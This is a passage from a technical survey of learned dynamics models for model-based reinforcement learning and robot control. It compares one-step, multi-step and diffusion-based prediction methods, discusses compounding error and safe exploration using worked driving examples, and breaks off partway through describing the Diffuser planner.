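Results on real robots are better. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a video model to train a robot arm on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, they recorded 50 real attempts per task, refitted the model on these and its original training data, and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. They then trained the policy on the successful attempts, both real and imagined. Its success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, of which the imagined attempts contributed 11.6.

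For safety, the model's predictions of failure are the more telling result. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded contacts between robot and object, 20 of which had failed. A model refitted only on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. With the policy's own attempts added to the training data, the model did so in only 1, but it wrongly predicted failure for 4 real successes, up from 2. The second model was trained on more data overall as well as more failures, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Still, a model trained only on expert demonstrations has few examples of failures, such as dropped blocks, to learn from.

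Other robot projects have adopted parts of the loop. *World-Gymnast* (2026) refits its model on about 100 new trajectories for each of four tasks. *DexWAC* (2026) trains on expert demonstrations and the policy's successful and failed attempts. It starts its imagined rollouts equally often from expert and policy data, and keeps them short to limit compounding error. *Rollback* (2026) reports that updating the model with real experience matters for improving the policy steadily.

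### Costs incurred while learning

In the car example, the loop learned how the brakes behave by hitting the barrier. "No regret" refers to prediction loss, so a no-regret learner can still crash. Ross and Bagnell's bound covers the average cost of all the policies the loop runs, but regret can be large in the early rounds, and an average doesn't show those rounds separately. Venkatraman's charts show only the best policy found so far, so they also omit how the worse policies performed along the way.

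The exploration half can also be dangerous. H-DAgger-MC takes random actions in the real environment. In Shooter this only wastes a few bullets, but a car that chooses its pedal pressure at random while approaching a barrier could hit it. Each training rollout also starts with a reset to a chosen kind of state. A simulator can do this instantly, but a test driver would have to bring the car back to 20 m/s in front of the barrier 500 times per round.

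Ross and Bagnell ended any training flight that strayed too far from hovering, because the helicopter would have needed recovery. They could simply stop the flight because it was simulated, but a real helicopter would need a pilot or a backup controller to take over. Guo and colleagues note that even with a robot arm on a table, people have to reset the objects and watch the robot, which limits how much data they can collect.

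Some recent methods restrict the policy while it learns. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a finite set of models consistent with the data and requires the policy to meet the constraints in all of them. If the car's planner used models with full-braking decelerations of 7.2, 7.5 and 8 m/s², it would allow 27.8 m for stopping and brake at 28 m on the first run. That run would still record full braking, without a crash. Under regularity conditions, the method guarantees safety with high probability throughout learning, and it worked on real robots. It offers less protection if the true system is worse than every model in the set.

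*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead starts from a cautious policy and improves on it. On a real race car, across five random seeds, the method met the safety constraint on average throughout learning and reached nearly optimal performance. The cautious policy came from a fixed dataset, which the researchers had collected with a policy trained in simulation. The method therefore kept the later learning safe, but it needed a reasonable policy to start from.

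## Models that predict many steps ahead in one call

The basic weakness of a one-step model is that it has to run on its own predictions, and changing the loss or the training data doesn't fix this. A **direct multi-step model** avoids the problem. It takes the car's speed, its distance from the barrier and the next 25 pedal pressures, and outputs the car's state after 25 steps without predicting the 24 states in between.

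The difficulty then moves elsewhere, as Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Myopic World Models*. A direct model's error after H steps is at most δ_H, its own largest error on the H-step task, with no factor of L to magnify it. But that task can get harder to learn as H grows. In the earlier example with a one-step error of 0.01, the fifty-step bound for a one-step model was 11.6 at L = 1.1 and 0.10 at L = 0.9. A direct model with a fifty-step error of 0.5 would therefore have the better guarantee in the first system and the worse one in the second. (*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares the two approaches for linear systems.)

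### A separate function for each horizon

Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple version in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their model is a set of H functions. The function T̂_h takes a state and the next h actions, and predicts the state after h steps. They train each function by ordinary regression on every recorded sequence of h steps.

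A policy has to see a state before it can choose an action, so a rollout goes like this:

1. The policy chooses a₁ at the real state s₁, and the model predicts ŝ₂ = T̂₁(s₁, a₁).
2. The policy chooses a₂ at ŝ₂, and the model predicts ŝ₃ = T̂₂(s₁, a₁, a₂).
3. The process continues in the same way, with every function starting from s₁.

Predicted states affect only the choice of actions, but errors can still spread through those actions. If the model places the car 2 m too close to the barrier, a policy that brakes at 26 m will brake one step early in the model, and every later function will receive the wrong pedal pressure.

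Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, compared bounds on the error in a policy's total reward over H steps:

one-step model: K · Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} (H − h) · (average one-step error at step h)

multi-step model: K · Σ_{h=1}^{H−1} (average error of T̂_h)

K measures how sharply the reward changes with the state. For H = 8, K = 1 and a one-step error of 0.01, the first bound is 0.28. If every T̂_h also has an error of 0.01, the second bound is 0.07. But if the error of T̂_h is h times 0.01, the second bound is also 0.28.

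The paper argues that the error grows slowly with h, but its analysis assumes that the training error is the same at every horizon, which leaves out much of the difficulty. The proof of the second bound also assumes that the policy acts the same way at predicted states as at real ones, which rules out the early braking described above.

In the 2018 experiments, the multi-step model generally had lower prediction error than the one-step model on the control tasks Cart Pole, Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Lunar Lander, except on Acrobot at short horizons. On the video game Breakout, the one-step model predicted well for three steps and then quickly became inaccurate. Ten steps ahead, it failed to place the ball correctly in every test example. The multi-step model placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball.

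The 2019 paper tested planning with horizons of up to 8 steps. When the models generated rollouts to estimate action values, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model on all three control tasks, averaged over 100 runs. It also helped an agent learn Lunar Lander faster by letting the agent look ahead before each action. The benefit was largest midway through training, because the model was still poor early on and the agent's value estimates were later good enough without it.

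One can also combine the functions. There are 128 ways to predict eight steps ahead, such as one call to T̂₈, eight calls to T̂₁, or T̂₃ followed by T̂₅. On Acrobot, averaging the predictions made in many of these ways was more accurate than using T̂₈ alone or T̂₁ eight times.

The drawback is that training H functions takes about H times as much computation as training one, and each function needs more inputs than the last. For a robot arm with 15 state variables and 5 motors, a one-step model has 20 inputs, while the function for 100 steps has 515. All 100 functions together have 26,750 inputs.

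### Replacing the actions with the controller's settings

A long action sequence often comes from a simple controller. In *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) therefore gave their model the controller's parameters instead of the actions. Their **trajectory-based model** takes the starting state, the number of steps h and the parameters, and outputs the state h steps later. For the same robot arm, with 15 controller parameters, the model has 31 inputs regardless of h.

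The model trains on every pair of earlier and later states in a recording, so a 200-step recording provides about 20,000 training pairs instead of 200. Many of these pairs overlap, so they contain much less information than 20,000 separate experiments would. Still, on the simulated arm, the model predicted more accurately than one-step models when both trained on only a few short recordings.

At horizons below 25 steps, the trajectory-based model was less accurate than one-step models. At long horizons, its squared error was up to ten times lower, even though the one-step models received the true action sequence. This held in simulation and on data from a real quadrotor. However, all the real flights used the same controller parameters, and Lambert and colleagues tested the model on flights from its training data, so the quadrotor result doesn't show that the model can predict a new flight.

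They also predicted the total reward of 100 simulated trajectories per task. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Prediction method | Cart-pole | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based model | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| One-step model, true actions | 0.057 | 0.485 |
| One-step model, actions chosen at predicted states | 0.979 | 0.072 |
| Network that predicts total reward directly | 0.446 | 0.074 |

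Letting the controller react to wrong predicted states made the one-step model's error 17 times as large on the cart-pole. It reduced the error on the arm, perhaps because that controller steers each joint towards a fixed angle, which also corrects errors in the arm's predicted position.

The model was harder to use for control. It worked well for tuning a fixed cart-pole controller, solving the task in two to four trials. When the planner made a single plan at the start, the trajectory-based model also led to higher rewards than a one-step model. But replanning at every step with a one-step model worked best. Replanning also makes the data less suitable for training a trajectory-based model, because it changes the controller's parameters, which must stay the same throughout the stretch that each training pair comes from.

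The model is reliable only for controllers similar to those in its training data. For the cart-pole, Lambert and colleagues varied the controllers by multiplying each of a good controller's four settings by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, so the data don't cover a controller with a setting three times the original. The approach also becomes unwieldy for neural-network policies. If the arm's policy had two hidden layers of 250 units, it would have about 68,000 parameters, far more than the 2,500 numbers needed to list its actions over 500 steps.

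### The any-step model

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined short jumps with ordinary rollouts in *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their model predicts the next state from the state k steps back and the k actions since, where k ranges from 1 to a maximum m. A single recurrent network processes the actions one by one, so its parameter count does not grow with k. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded state and reward, averaged over all values of k.

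During a rollout, the policy chooses an action at the latest state, and the algorithm picks k at random for the next prediction. After the first few steps, the earlier states are predictions too, so errors still compound, but over fewer model calls. With m = 5, each prediction starts three steps back on average, so a prediction 100 steps ahead depends on about 33 chained predictions instead of 100.

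Comparing predictions made with different values of k also gives a measure of uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, predictions from one, two and three steps back should agree, because training fitted them all to the same recorded states. Where data are scarce, they can disagree. For example, predictions of 12.0, 12.1 and 12.2 m/s for the car's next speed have a variance of 0.007, while predictions of 12.0, 12.6 and 13.5 m/s have a variance of 0.38. Lin and colleagues add the model's predicted noise to this variance, multiply the total by a constant β, and subtract the result from the reward, so that the policy avoids states where the predictions disagree.

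On two benchmark datasets, this signal had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual error. The disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained one-step models, serves the same purpose and had correlations of 0.94 and 0.91. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is not guaranteed to bound the error, and predictions can agree while all being wrong. For example, at full pedal pressure, the car model fitted only to half braking subtracts 0.8 m/s per step from any starting point. Predictions from every distance therefore agree exactly, giving an uncertainty of zero while the speed error grows by 0.05 m/s per step.

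Lin and colleagues first tested the model with a policy that kept collecting new data. On a simulated humanoid, the policy matched the final performance of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without a dynamics model, after 150,000 environment steps. One earlier model-based method was equally fast, another needed about 200,000 steps, and the rest had not reached that level after 300,000.

They then trained policies from fixed datasets. The clearest comparison is with MOPO, an earlier method that uses an ensemble of one-step models, because Lin and colleagues kept its algorithm and replaced only the dynamics model. MOBILE had the best average among the other earlier methods. Scores are normalised, with higher scores better:

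| Benchmark | MOPO | MOBILE | Any-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 70.3 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 28.5 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| D4RL AntMaze (6 datasets) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 37.7 |

Lower compounding error does not fully explain these gains. On the humanoid, the any-step model and an ensemble had similar squared errors. Lin and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the variety of predictions, which smooths the policy's value estimates. On nine D4RL datasets, choosing k at random gave an average score of 96.9. Always using the largest k feeds back fewer predictions but scored 84.6. Averaging the predictions for all values of k scored 65.6.

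The jumps are also short, with a maximum of 2 to 5 steps in the experiments. In tests on four datasets, going beyond 5 brought no further benefit. Memory use grows with m. On one task with m = 5, training the any-step model took 7.9 GB, compared with 3.5 GB for MOPO, even though MOPO had twice as many parameters. Lin and colleagues also expect the any-step model to work poorly in highly random environments.

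### Longer predictions in 2026

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The earlier network received the starting state again with every action. The new one encodes the state once, then reads only actions for a window of up to m steps. It then encodes its latest prediction and starts another window. With five-step windows, a 1,000-step rollout would feed a prediction back 199 times, instead of 999 times with one-step predictions. The algorithm runs m rollouts in parallel, with windows starting at different times, and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty signal.

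Lin and colleagues' bound on the error in a policy's return includes a term for model error. For the direct model, this term is proportional to δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^m)), where δ is the largest total-variation error at any distance up to m steps. For a one-step model, it is proportional to δ₁/(1 − γ)², where δ₁ is the one-step error. At γ = 0.99 and m = 5, the direct model has the tighter bound as long as δ is less than 4.9 times δ₁. Lin and colleagues report that their model met this condition in tests.

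According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ADM-v2 was the first successful method to use full-length rollouts for learning from fixed data. The paper's own method has no uncertainty penalty. The paper found that performance is more sensitive to compounding errors without one, so its method cuts rollouts short when necessary.

Li, Xia and colleagues trained for much longer jumps. Their model compresses a sequence of up to 100 actions into one vector with a transformer, then predicts only the final state. They compared it with the any-step model on a simulated humanoid, training the latter once for jumps of up to 3 steps and once for jumps of up to 100. The table gives the squared error after normalising the state variables:

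| Steps ahead | New model, trained to 100 | Any-step model, trained to 3 | Any-step model, trained to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

Most of the long-range improvement came from the longer training horizon, since the any-step model improved almost as much with the same training. The improvement came with lower accuracy at one step, where the new model had about twice the error of the model trained on short jumps. The training horizon also limited how far the new model could predict accurately. When Li and colleagues trained it only up to 50 steps, its error rose sharply beyond that.

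These tests used actions from the same kind of policy as the training data. With random actions, the new model's error at 100 steps rose from 0.27 to 0.61. This matters for planners, which often try actions that are not in the training data. Li and colleagues did not test the model on control tasks.

### Why a list of actions cannot replace a policy

In a deterministic system, a policy always produces the same actions from the same starting state, so a list of actions can describe what it does. In a random system, the policy's actions can also depend on chance events, so one list is not enough. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in half of all drives. A driver who brakes only when this happens never hits anyone and completes the other half of the drives without stopping. No fixed list of pedal pressures can do both, because the car would either stop in every drive or hit the pedestrian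 in half of them.

Training data from drivers who react to what they see create a more dangerous problem. If every recorded driver braked for the pedestrian, every recording without braking comes from a drive in which nobody stepped out. A direct model given only the starting state and the list of actions will learn that never braking is safe, because in the data nobody stepped out whenever the driver didn't brake. A one-step model receives the state at each step, so it can first predict that a pedestrian appears in half the drives. It may still predict the collision badly, because the data contain no examples of driving on after a pedestrian steps out, but it does not infer from the lack of braking that the road is empty.

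*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) presents a model that takes a state, one action and a number n, rather than a list of actions. It generates a possible state n steps later, assuming the agent follows a given policy after that action. Older geometric horizon models also predict under a policy, but they draw the number of steps at random and do not output it. They must therefore also learn to predict very distant states, which is difficult.

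Few recordings follow the policy under study for n steps, so the model is trained partly on its own predictions. Its training target for n + 1 steps ahead is its own n-step prediction from the recorded next state, with the policy choosing the action there. The trained model can predict many steps ahead in one call, but errors can still pass from shorter horizons to longer ones during training. Chung and colleagues therefore begin with short horizons and also cap the longest ones. On 100 simulated tasks, their method had a 14 percent higher average success rate than the strongest alternative. The model's predictions apply to only one policy, so they have to change when the policy changes.

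### Unsafe states between the start and the end

Suppose a car travelling at a constant 20 m/s is 5 m from a junction 10 m wide, and the light is red. One second later, the car is 5 m past the junction. A model that predicts only this final state can be perfectly accurate and still give the plan a cost of 0, because the car ran the red light between the two states the planner checked.

The planner can find the violation by making more predictions. If it predicts the position every tenth of a second, five of the predicted positions lie inside the junction. Direct models that accept any horizon allow this, and Li and colleagues used theirs to generate 70 consecutive frames of the video game Pong, each directly from the first frame. But predictions made separately may not form one possible trajectory. *SurgTransfer* (2026), a model of surgical video, instead generates all the frames of a clip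 together from one image and a summary of the action.

Separate predictions for each moment are enough to calculate the expected total cost, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, but not the probability of at least one violation. If a car has a 5 percent chance of being in a forbidden area at each of two moments, and each violation has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is 0.1. The chance of at least one violation is 5 percent if the same drives go wrong both times, and 10 percent if different drives do.

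One could also train a network to predict the total cost directly, which would remove the need to check each state. Lambert and colleagues' tests suggest that this is less accurate, at least for rewards. On both of their tasks, the network that predicted total reward directly had a much larger error than the trajectory-based model.

A deterministic model can miss a danger even when the planner checks every step. Asadi, Kim and colleagues tested a small maze game in which the player must avoid a ghost that moves at random. A deterministic model predicted the ghost's average movement, which was zero, so a planner using it would treat the squares next to the ghost as safe. They then trained several functions for each horizon, each with its own probability, to represent the ghost's possible moves. This model learned almost perfectly how likely the ghost was to be in each position two steps later,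 and planning with it worked clearly better.

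## When multi-step training lowers error and when it raises it

Direct models and multi-step losses can improve or worsen long-range predictions. For linear systems, the outcome depends on whether the sensors measure the whole state. In *Learning with Imperfect Models*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared chained one-step models with direct models mathematically and tested multi-step losses numerically. Their follow-up, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, adds proofs for multi-step losses and an analysis of control.

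### Three ways to fit a linear system

The system is stable, so disturbances die out, but fresh random noise pushes on it at every step. From a recording of N steps, one fits a model that predicts the next H measurements from the latest measurement and the coming actions. There are three candidates:

- a one-step model fitted with the one-step loss and applied H times;
- the same one-step model fitted with an equally weighted multi-step loss;
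- a direct multi-step model, with a separate linear function for each of the H steps.

One of the test systems had two state variables and one action, and the models predicted five steps ahead. The one-step models had 6 parameters and the direct model had 70.

### If the sensors measure the whole state

With full observation, all three models approach the true system as N grows, and the excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Somalwar and colleagues proved that the model with the one-step loss has the lowest excess error in the limit of large N, the one with the multi-step loss comes next, and the direct model has the highest. (Ties are possible.)

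The one-step loss gives lower error because it counts each random disturbance once. A gust that pushes the car at step one also shifts its position at steps two, three and four, so a multi-step loss counts the same gust several times. In this setting the one-step fit reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an estimate, so no other loss can improve on it. The direct model has the added disadvantage of estimating the factor for each step separately. If the state shrinks by a factor a at each step, the correct factors for later steps are a², a³ and so on, but the direct model doesn't use the fact that they are powers of the same number.

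Take one state variable and no actions, x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), where w is noise with variance 1. The one-step estimate of a has a variance of about (1 − a²)/N. Squaring the estimate to predict two steps ahead multiplies a small error by 2a, and the state has variance 1/(1 − a²), so the excess error is

(2a)² · (1 − a²)/N · 1/(1 − a²) = 4a²/N.

For the direct model, the formulas in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* give (1 + 3a²)/N, which is larger whenever the system is stable. At ten steps, the excess errors multiplied by N are:

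| a | Chained one-step model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 88 |

When a is 0.5, the present state has almost no effect on the state ten steps later. The chained model predicts this even if its estimate of a is slightly off, because the tenth power of any number near 0.5 is tiny, while the direct model has to learn it from noisy data. The chained model's advantage disappears as a approaches 1, but in systems with several variables it remains as long as at least one eigenvalue stays below 1.

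These differences are small when there is plenty of data. With a = 0.9 and 1,000 recorded steps, the excess errors are 0.015 and 0.031, while the unavoidable error at ten steps is 4.6.

### If part of the state is hidden

If the sensors are noisy or miss some variables, but the model still uses the latest reading as the full state, the model class is misspecified. Some excess error then remains no matter how much data one collects. The order reverses for this remaining error. It is lowest for the direct model, higher for the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, and highest for the one-step model trained with a one-step loss.

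The direct model minimises the error over all linear predictors. Rollouts of one-step models are a subset of these predictors, so none has a lower error than the direct model. Minimising the multi-step loss gives the rollout with the lowest error in that subset. Minimising the one-step loss gives a rollout from the same subset, but that loss measures only the first step's error, so the rollout's error cannot be lower and is usually higher.

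For example, suppose a lane-keeping system removes 10 percent of a car's offset from the lane centre at every step, so a = 0.9, while random gusts push the car. A sensor measures the offset with noise, and 80 percent of the variance in its readings comes from the real offset. If the sensor reads 1 m, the best estimate of the real offset is 0.8 m, and the best prediction h steps later is 0.8 × 0.9^h m. A one-step model therefore learns to multiply the reading by 0.72, which is correct for h = 1. Chaining the model over h steps multiplies the reading by 0.72^h, or 0.8^h × 0.9^h, which applies the discount for sensor noise at every step instead of once.

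The table shows the predicted offset, in metres, after a reading of 1 m:

| Steps ahead | Direct model (best possible) | One-step loss | One-step model fitted only at step ten | One-step model fitted equally to steps 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The chained model predicts that the car will be 4 cm from the centre after ten steps, but the best prediction is 28 cm. A planner using this model would rely too much on the car returning to the centre on its own.

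A one-step model fitted only at step ten multiplies the offset by 0.88 per step, because 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28, the correct factor over ten steps. Its one-step prediction is then wrong, at 0.88 instead of 0.72. No single per-step factor fits every horizon. Fitting all ten steps equally gives 0.86, which removes 93 percent of the excess squared error summed over the ten steps. Most of the remaining excess error is in the first two steps. The direct model avoids this compromise because it has a separate factor for each step.

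The chained model can also predict values that are too large. Somalwar and colleagues give an example in which the sensor measures one variable, such as position, but does not measure another that pushes it, such as a drift. Left alone, each shrinks by 10 percent per step. In the data, a large position usually comes with a drift in the same direction, so the next position is nearly as large, and the one-step model learns a factor of 0.99. Starting from a reading of 1, it predicts 0.57 after fifty steps, when the best prediction is 0.03.

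Fitting the model at several horizons can reveal this kind of problem. In the lane example, fits at one, two, five and ten steps give per-step factors of 0.72, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.88. If the sensor measured the state exactly, all four would be about 0.90, apart from sampling error. A steady change with the horizon therefore suggests that the readings do not fully capture the state.

The result also depends on the model having no memory. A model that receives past readings can, for example, infer speed from two successive positions. It may therefore be close to well specified, in which case the argument for the one-step loss applies again. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* estimates the missing variables before training. It applies a smoother, an algorithm that uses both earlier and later measurements, to the entire recording, and then trains the network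 as if the estimates were true states.

### Which kind of noise

The reversal helps explain why Benechehab and colleagues found multi-step losses useful mainly on noisy data. They added the noise to the sensor readings, which also serve as the model's inputs. But data can be noisy in two ways, which have opposite effects on training.

In the worked example by Benechehab and colleagues, where only the sensor was noisy, estimating θ = 0.78 from the second step gave 41 percent of the variance of the one-step estimate. If the noise instead pushes the system itself, as gusts push a car, the state at the second step contains two disturbances rather than one. The variance is then 116 percent of the one-step variance, so the second step gives a less precise estimate than the first.

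*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in simulated forecasting problems. Chained models tended to do better when process noise was large relative to measurement noise, while direct models did better when measurement noise dominated.

They also identified nonlinear models as a case that the linear proof does not cover. A direct linear model can represent any rollout of a linear one-step model, but a direct nonlinear model may not be able to represent the rollout of a one-step model of the same form. For example, if a system squares its state at each step, a quadratic one-step model can predict two steps ahead perfectly by squaring twice, but a quadratic direct model cannot, because the result is the fourth power of the initial state.

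Green and colleagues tested this on ETTm1, a standard forecasting dataset, using networks with only two hidden units so that capacity would limit accuracy. At two steps ahead, the chained network had lower average error than the direct one on both training and test data, though its results varied more between runs. Larger networks could represent the two-step function more easily, so the result applies mainly to small models.

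### What happened in control

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* also tests the models inside a controller. An MPC planner planned actions 20 steps ahead to keep both the measurements and the actions small. The results are averages over 2,500 simulated datasets of up to 3,000 steps each.

With full observation, the one-step loss gave the best predictions and the best control. The direct model predicted worse than the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss, but its controller's excess cost shrank faster as data grew. This is possible because a controller's cost depends on the errors that change its actions, while the prediction score also counts errors that may not affect them. Somalwar and colleagues proved that the one-step loss beats the multi-step loss in this setting, up to a term that vanishes as the planning horizon grows. They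 have no corresponding theorem for the direct model.

Under partial observation, some models failed to give a stabilising controller. The system had two state variables, with eigenvalues a and 0.75, and the sensor measured only one of the variables, with noise. At a = 0.6, the model trained with the one-step loss failed to give a stabilising controller when data were scarce. At a = 0.75, only the direct model gave a stabilising controller.

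Both eigenvalues are below 1, so this system would have settled down without a controller. The controllers built on the two one-step models made it unstable, as when each steering correction in a car swings wider than the last.

Somalwar and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, a controller computed from a sufficiently accurate model stabilises the system, and the direct model is the most accurate. Second, the slowest-fading disturbances matter most for stability and cause most of the long-range error, so training on many steps emphasises them. But the multi-step loss also emphasises them, and it still failed at a = 0.75. These results come from numerical examples with controllers that react only to the latest reading, and no theorem yet establishes when the direct model will succeed.

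### Which systems compound errors most

The type of observation determines which training method is better, but the amount of error to reduce depends largely on the system. In the linear experiments by Lambert and colleagues, two large sources of error were eigenvalues close to 1 and the effect of the actions. The researchers randomly chose how strongly the actions pushed each state variable, with new values for each trajectory, and the model had no access to these values. When they removed the actions' effect, the error fell about a hundredfold.

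Those hidden numbers left the state only partially observed, so a good part of the error came from missing information that no change to the network could supply. Changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data made little difference. Lambert and colleagues tested only one-step training, so their results do not show how much a multi-step loss would have helped.

They also compared models on a simulated cart-pole, robot arm and quadrotor. Some models predicted the next state and others the change in state, and some were groups of networks that output probabilities. No type was best on all three. A model that always predicted zero was surprisingly competitive over long horizons, although it would be useless for control.

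The state representation had a clearer effect. When a joint turns past 360 degrees, its angle jumps back to 0, which is hard for a network to learn. Replacing each of the arm's joint angles with its sine and cosine removed the jump and clearly lowered both the error over the first 50 steps and the level at which the error flattened out.

The model of a real 27-gram quadrotor used only partial observations, three angles describing the quadrotor's tilt and heading. Most of the recorded flights ended in failure, some because the quadrotor drifted into a wall. The model's state did not include position, so even perfect predictions of the angles would not have directly indicated an approaching collision. Predictions a given number of steps ahead were more accurate when the data came from a slower control loop, even though each step covered more time.

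### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Somalwar and colleagues saw the ranking reverse again in a small nonlinear system with two variables, p and q, where p² affects the next q. When the models had full observation and received p, q and p², the one-step loss was best at horizons from 5 to 25 steps. When they received only a noisy reading of q, the direct model was best. This is a mild test because supplying p² makes the system's average behaviour nearly linear.

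Neural networks only partly follow the pattern. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* compares losses on 18 simulated systems whose next state depends only on the current state and random noise. Every multi-step loss that trained stably did better than one-step likelihood, which should have done best if the linear result carried over.

Part of the reason is the scoring rule. In one simulated system, a point moves around a loop at varying speed, and 82 percent of the training samples come from the slow parts. Large errors in the fast parts led the likelihood-trained model to overestimate the noise everywhere. CRPS penalises large errors less severely than likelihood does, and training with it gave noise estimates close to the truth. The best results on this system came from CRPS with teacher forcing, so the gain did not come from training on the model's own predictions.

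It mattered much more on data from a real balancing robot, the Mini Wheelbot, where the recorded state probably leaves out relevant information:

| Training | Median one-step squared error | Median error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step likelihood | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| Teacher-forced likelihood, 40 steps | 0.005 | 0.403 |
| Teacher-forced CRPS, 40 steps | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Free-running CRPS, 40 steps | 0.010 | 0.021 |

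Compared with teacher-forced CRPS, free-running CRPS doubled the one-step error but cut the error after 100 steps to about a tenth. Summing the likelihood over 40 steps under teacher forcing did not help. Free running with likelihood instead of CRPS made the gradients explode on every chaotic system in the simulated tests. Free-running CRPS also raises a safety concern because, on several simulated systems, its predicted ranges contained the true outcome less often than those of an earlier free-running method.

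*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* replicates *Robotic World Model* and also finds that free running improves long-range accuracy but reduces short-range accuracy. The short-range decline is less certain in the replication, because teacher forcing was better at one step on only six of the ten held-out episodes. The advantage of free running was smallest within the eight steps used for training and grew beyond them. Among the other types of network trained both ways, free running reduced the long-range error of a simple feed-forward network and a transformer, but at the settings tested both remained worse than predicting the average state.

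Gains can be modest when one-step training already gives stable rollouts. *Learning Aerosol Coagulation Dynamics in Latent Space with a Scale-Covariant Neural ODE* (2026) models how airborne particles collide and stick together. With the same architecture, multi-step training lowered the error after 48 hours from 5.58 to 4.54 percent.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026), training a fluid-flow forecasting model on its own rollouts made its first steps less accurate in both flows tested. The paper suggests this happened because the states fed back during training were averages, which the network could not distinguish from real states. This resembles the lane example, where fitting distant steps also made the nearest ones less accurate. The researchers used the multi-step model for one flow and the one-step model for the other.

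Multi-step training can greatly improve planning. In *Beyond a single latent space*, the planner uses a fast model for short steps and a slow one for long steps. Replacing one-step training with rollout training in both models raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent on a task with a distant goal.

The results of Li and colleagues on simulated robots are the hardest to explain with the linear theory. The dynamics were deterministic, and each prediction started from the positions and velocities of all the joints, so the state was fully observed. Yet on a humanoid driven by a trained policy, their direct model had a squared error of 5.8 after 100 steps, compared with 17.5 for MoSim, a chained model with some physics built in. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics, but a network trained on a limited number of falls and foot contacts may never represent them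 exactly.

MoSim did better when the robots moved at random. On a one-legged hopper, its one-step error was 0.01, against 0.37 for the direct model, and the two were about equal after 100 steps. On a two-legged runner, MoSim was less accurate at 100 steps, the longest horizon in the direct model's training, but more accurate at 200, with an error of 0.32 against 0.51. But in three of the eight combinations of robot and data, MoSim's rollouts became numerically unstable before 200 steps.

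## Generating a whole plan at once with diffusion and sequence models

The methods described so far predict the results of actions that a separate planner or policy has chosen. A **whole-trajectory model** generates the actions and the resulting states together. The most common type is the **diffusion planner**, which starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise in stages until a plan remains. It only partly avoids compounding error, although researchers often credit it with avoiding the problem because it doesn't feed each predicted state back in to get the next.

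### From random numbers to a braking plan

Diffuser, the best-known diffusion planner, comes from *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022). It treats a plan as an array with one column per time step, holding the state and the action. A correct braking plan for the car begins like this:

| | Now | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 0 | 1.96 | 3.85 | 5.66 |
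| Speed (m/s) | 20.00 | 19.25 | 18.50 | 17.75 |
| Pedal pressure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training adds noise to recorded arrays and teaches a network to recognise it. If x₀ is a recorded array, with its rows scaled to a similar range, the noisy version at level k is

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε,

where ε is an array of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The factor ᾱ_k falls from 1 at level 0 to nearly 0 at the highest level, K. The network ε_θ sees the noisy array and its noise level, and training minimises

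‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k)‖²,

averaged over recordings, noise levels and random draws. For example, if a scaled speed is 0.5, ᾱ_k is 0.64 and the noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. A network that correctly estimates the noise as 1 gives back the speed, since (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. The network has to infer the noise from the other entries, so it must learn how positions, speeds and pedal pressures fit together.

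To make a plan, Diffuser goes through these steps:

1. Fill an array with random noise.
2. Overwrite the first state with the car's current state.
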